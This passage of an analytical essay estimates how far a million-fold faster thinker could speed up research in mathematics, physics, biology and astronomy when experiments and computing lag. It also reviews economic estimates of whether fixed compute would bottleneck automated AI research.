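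The waiting formula from the LessWrong argument had two shares, one for thinking and one for computers. Kelly's objection calls for a third. Let t, c and e be the shares of a research project's time that go to thinking, computing and physical experiment, and let n, m and q be the factors by which each becomes faster. The whole project then becomes faster by

g = 1/(t/n + c/m + e/q).

A 100-day project might consist of 60 days of thinking, 30 of computing and 10 of experiments. If thinking speeds up a million-fold, parallel hardware and better algorithms make the computing 1,000 times faster, and the experiments take as long as ever, the em spends 5 seconds thinking, 43 minutes waiting for computers and ten days waiting for experiments. It finishes about ten times as fast as a human. If it can run the experiments ten at a time without losing anything, they take one day, and the speedup rises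 to about 97-fold.

The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Thinking faster by | Computing faster by | Experiments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | As before | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | As before | 7.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | As before | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | As before | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Half of them ten at a time | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | All of them ten at a time | 97 |

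For a project like this, the disagreement between Cannell and his commenters makes little difference once computing is ten times faster. Another hundredfold improvement in computing raises the gain only from 7.7 to 10, and the extra factor of a thousand in thinking speed adds almost nothing. The gain depends almost entirely on the experiments, including how many must wait for earlier results. If half of them must wait, the gain falls from 97 to 18.

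The formula assumes that the three activities never overlap, so it overstates the em's advantage when they do. Human scientists usually have other work to do while an experiment runs. Suppose a biologist's mice take 100 days to respond to a diet, and she does all 60 days of the project's thinking in the meantime. The project takes her 100 days, and it would take an em 100 days too. The experimental share should therefore include every day spent running an experiment that the next stage depends on, whether or not anyone is busy.

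### From mathematics to astronomy

The shares in the next table are guesses, meant to represent typical projects in five fields. Thinking is a million times faster throughout.

| Field | Thinking / computing / experiment (%) | Gain with computing 10 times faster | Gain with computing 1,000 times faster | The same, with experiments ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 99 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 |
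| Algorithm theory | 90 / 10 / 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Simulation-based physics | 50 / 50 / 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Laboratory biology | 40 / 10 / 50 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Astronomy | 40 / 30 / 30 | 3 | 3.3 | 33 |

Mathematics is the field that a speedup would most clearly help. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that it was limited only by how fast people think, except in rare cases where they used computers. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof, which a million-fold em would experience in under four minutes. A referee then found a gap that took roughly another year to repair. An em could repair such a gap in half a minute, but it would wait months if it relied on human referees to find it. Mathematicians also use computers more than they did in 2013, partly to check proofs, so even a 1% share for computing may be too low. If the share were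 10%, mathematics would gain no more from the speedup than algorithm theory would.

In algorithm theory, the em can invent a method and prove that it works without running it. The 10% for computing covers trials on real data, which the em needs because it can't learn enough from proofs about how a method behaves in ordinary cases.

How much faster a simulation-based physics project would go depends almost entirely on the kind of simulation. A factor of 1,000 is easy to reach when the work consists of many independent runs. For simulations of moving atoms, the best recent improvement was a wafer-sized chip's 457-fold gain over a conventional supercomputer, which would make the whole project about 900 times faster. When the only way to save time is to start later time steps before earlier ones finish, as in calculating planetary orbits, the simulation ran 6.7 times faster and the project would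 gain about 13-fold. Somebody also has to compare the simulation with nature at some point, so experiment's share can be zero only within a single project.

Laboratory biology gains almost nothing from faster computing. A gut bacterium in good conditions divides about every 20 minutes, which is 38 subjective years for the em. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, so following them for 20 divisions would take 55,000 subjective years. A study of ageing in mice takes two or three calendar years. The only large gain would come from running experiments in parallel, which biologists already do with plates that hold 96 or 384 small samples. The factor of ten in the table must be in addition to what they do now.

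Astronomers can use more telescopes, but some delays come from the objects they observe. A planet that orbits its star once a year dims the star's light once a year. Astronomers usually want to see three dips before they accept that the planet exists, and the third comes two years after the first, however many telescopes they use.

### Changing the work to suit the mind

A fixed set of shares may underestimate how much science an em could do, because the em would work differently from a human. It could choose better experiments, get more out of existing data, or take up problems that need mostly thought.

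The gain is roughly inversely proportional to the number of experiments needed. If careful thought made four-fifths of the experiments in the 100-day project unnecessary, the gain would rise from 10 to 49. As with program tests, the em could usefully think for years of its own time to avoid a single experiment.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of time. Suppose a biologist wants the lowest dose at which a drug works, out of 1,000 possible doses, and each test takes a day. Testing one dose a day from the bottom up would take about 500 days on average. If she tests the middle dose, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, she can find the answer in ten days with ten samples. She can also find it in two days with two rounds of about 31 samples each, or in one day by testing all the doses at once. An em would save a lot of time by choosing one of these designs, but any competent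 human would choose one too. The em has an advantage only where a good design exists and is too hard for humans to find. More thinking also can't increase the number of possibilities that ten tests can separate, which is at most 1,024 because each test has two outcomes.

Kelly's claim that physicists would learn nothing new without new instruments is too strong as a general rule about science, because old data can hold more than people have noticed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune there on the first night he looked. Yudkowsky pictures a whole civilisation working on its stored observations as codebreakers work on a cipher.

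Le Verrier then tried the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from the predictions, and in 1859 he proposed another planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the irregularity with his new theory of gravity. The crucial clue had therefore been available for 56 years, and a million-fold em could do 56 years of thinking in about half an hour. But people had to look at the sky to find out which of Le Verrier's two planets was real.

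Yudkowsky relied most on the example of protein structure. He suggested in 2013 that if somebody could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted many structures almost as accurately as laboratories can measure them. This was a success for computing, but the program had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, because predicting protein shapes was only one of many obstacles. Chan and colleagues still list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the things that very advanced AI might one day bring.

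Moving to problems limited by thought is the easiest of the three changes, and Cannell advised it from the start. By the table's figures, the em could do 91,000 years of a mathematician's work in a calendar year, or two years of a biologist's. Unless people value a biologist's year 45,000 times as highly as a mathematician's, the em should do mathematics. It can still do biology as well, since a ten-day experiment leaves it 27,000 subjective years to prove theorems.

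The value of the theorems would grow more slowly than their number, because the em would presumably solve the most useful problems first. More mathematics would help biologists and astronomers with some of their problems, but biologists would still have to observe cells to learn what is in them. Economists have recently tried to estimate from data how much abundant thought is worth when everything else stays scarce.

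### Fast researchers with a fixed stock of computers

The data come from companies that develop AI. Several of them hope to hand their research over to AI systems, which would be like hiring an enormous number of fast researchers. These researchers would still have to test their ideas by training models on the computers the company already owned. Since 2025 people have argued over whether this would stall them, which is the same question Cannell raised, but about a company's computers instead of a workstation.

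Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute (computing power) becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies that want to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The usual formula for research effort F, from compute K and labour L, is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 - γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ - 1)/σ,

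and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research, however much labour a company adds. The formula for three shares of research time belongs to the same family, with σ equal to 0.5.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out an example with ρ = -0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. In that example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by at most about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32.

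In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

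But the companies' leading models also became much larger, and researchers may need larger experiments to learn what works at the largest scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The new estimate was -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory does not allow negative values. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

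The next table applies the formula to a stock of compute that never changes, with equal weights on compute and labour.

| Source of σ | σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula for shares of research time | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forethought's example | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
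| Borderline case | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

The same 27 observations thus support anything from no gain to a gain of several hundred thousand-fold. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the data are weak. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no measurements of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would cancel out of the comparison between years if it stayed constant, but a changing one could ruin both estimates. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation for near-frontier experiments, so the excellent fit of that version is only weak evidence for it.

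The one-third figure looks doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula, because nobody understands well enough how human and AI researchers differ.

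Part of the disagreement is about whether more thinking would let researchers rely on smaller experiments. If they could learn what works in a large model from tests at a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run 1,000 times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that AI researchers already sometimes extrapolate from very small models, and that further research might improve these methods. But small experiments may reveal little about what happens at ever larger scales. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed.

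Other estimates depend on the same point. Chan and colleagues use a quantity r, the return to research effort, which must exceed 1 for fully automated research to keep accelerating. They report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where correcting for compute, with a weight of two-thirds, cuts r about threefold. An r between 0.4 and 0.6 would mean that progress slows down. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much compute matters, which would provide better evidence than anything now available.

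Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's AI systems help with AI research. They roughly calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

No later work has settled the question. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* traces a disagreement between two sets of forecasters to a quantity that has no historical precedent and cannot yet be measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves it to future research.

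Whatever the value of σ, the formula accounts for how much compute researchers have but not for how long a single experiment takes. A large AI training run can last three months or more, and three months would be 250,000 subjective years for a million-fold researcher. Companies can sometimes improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or train more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow research.
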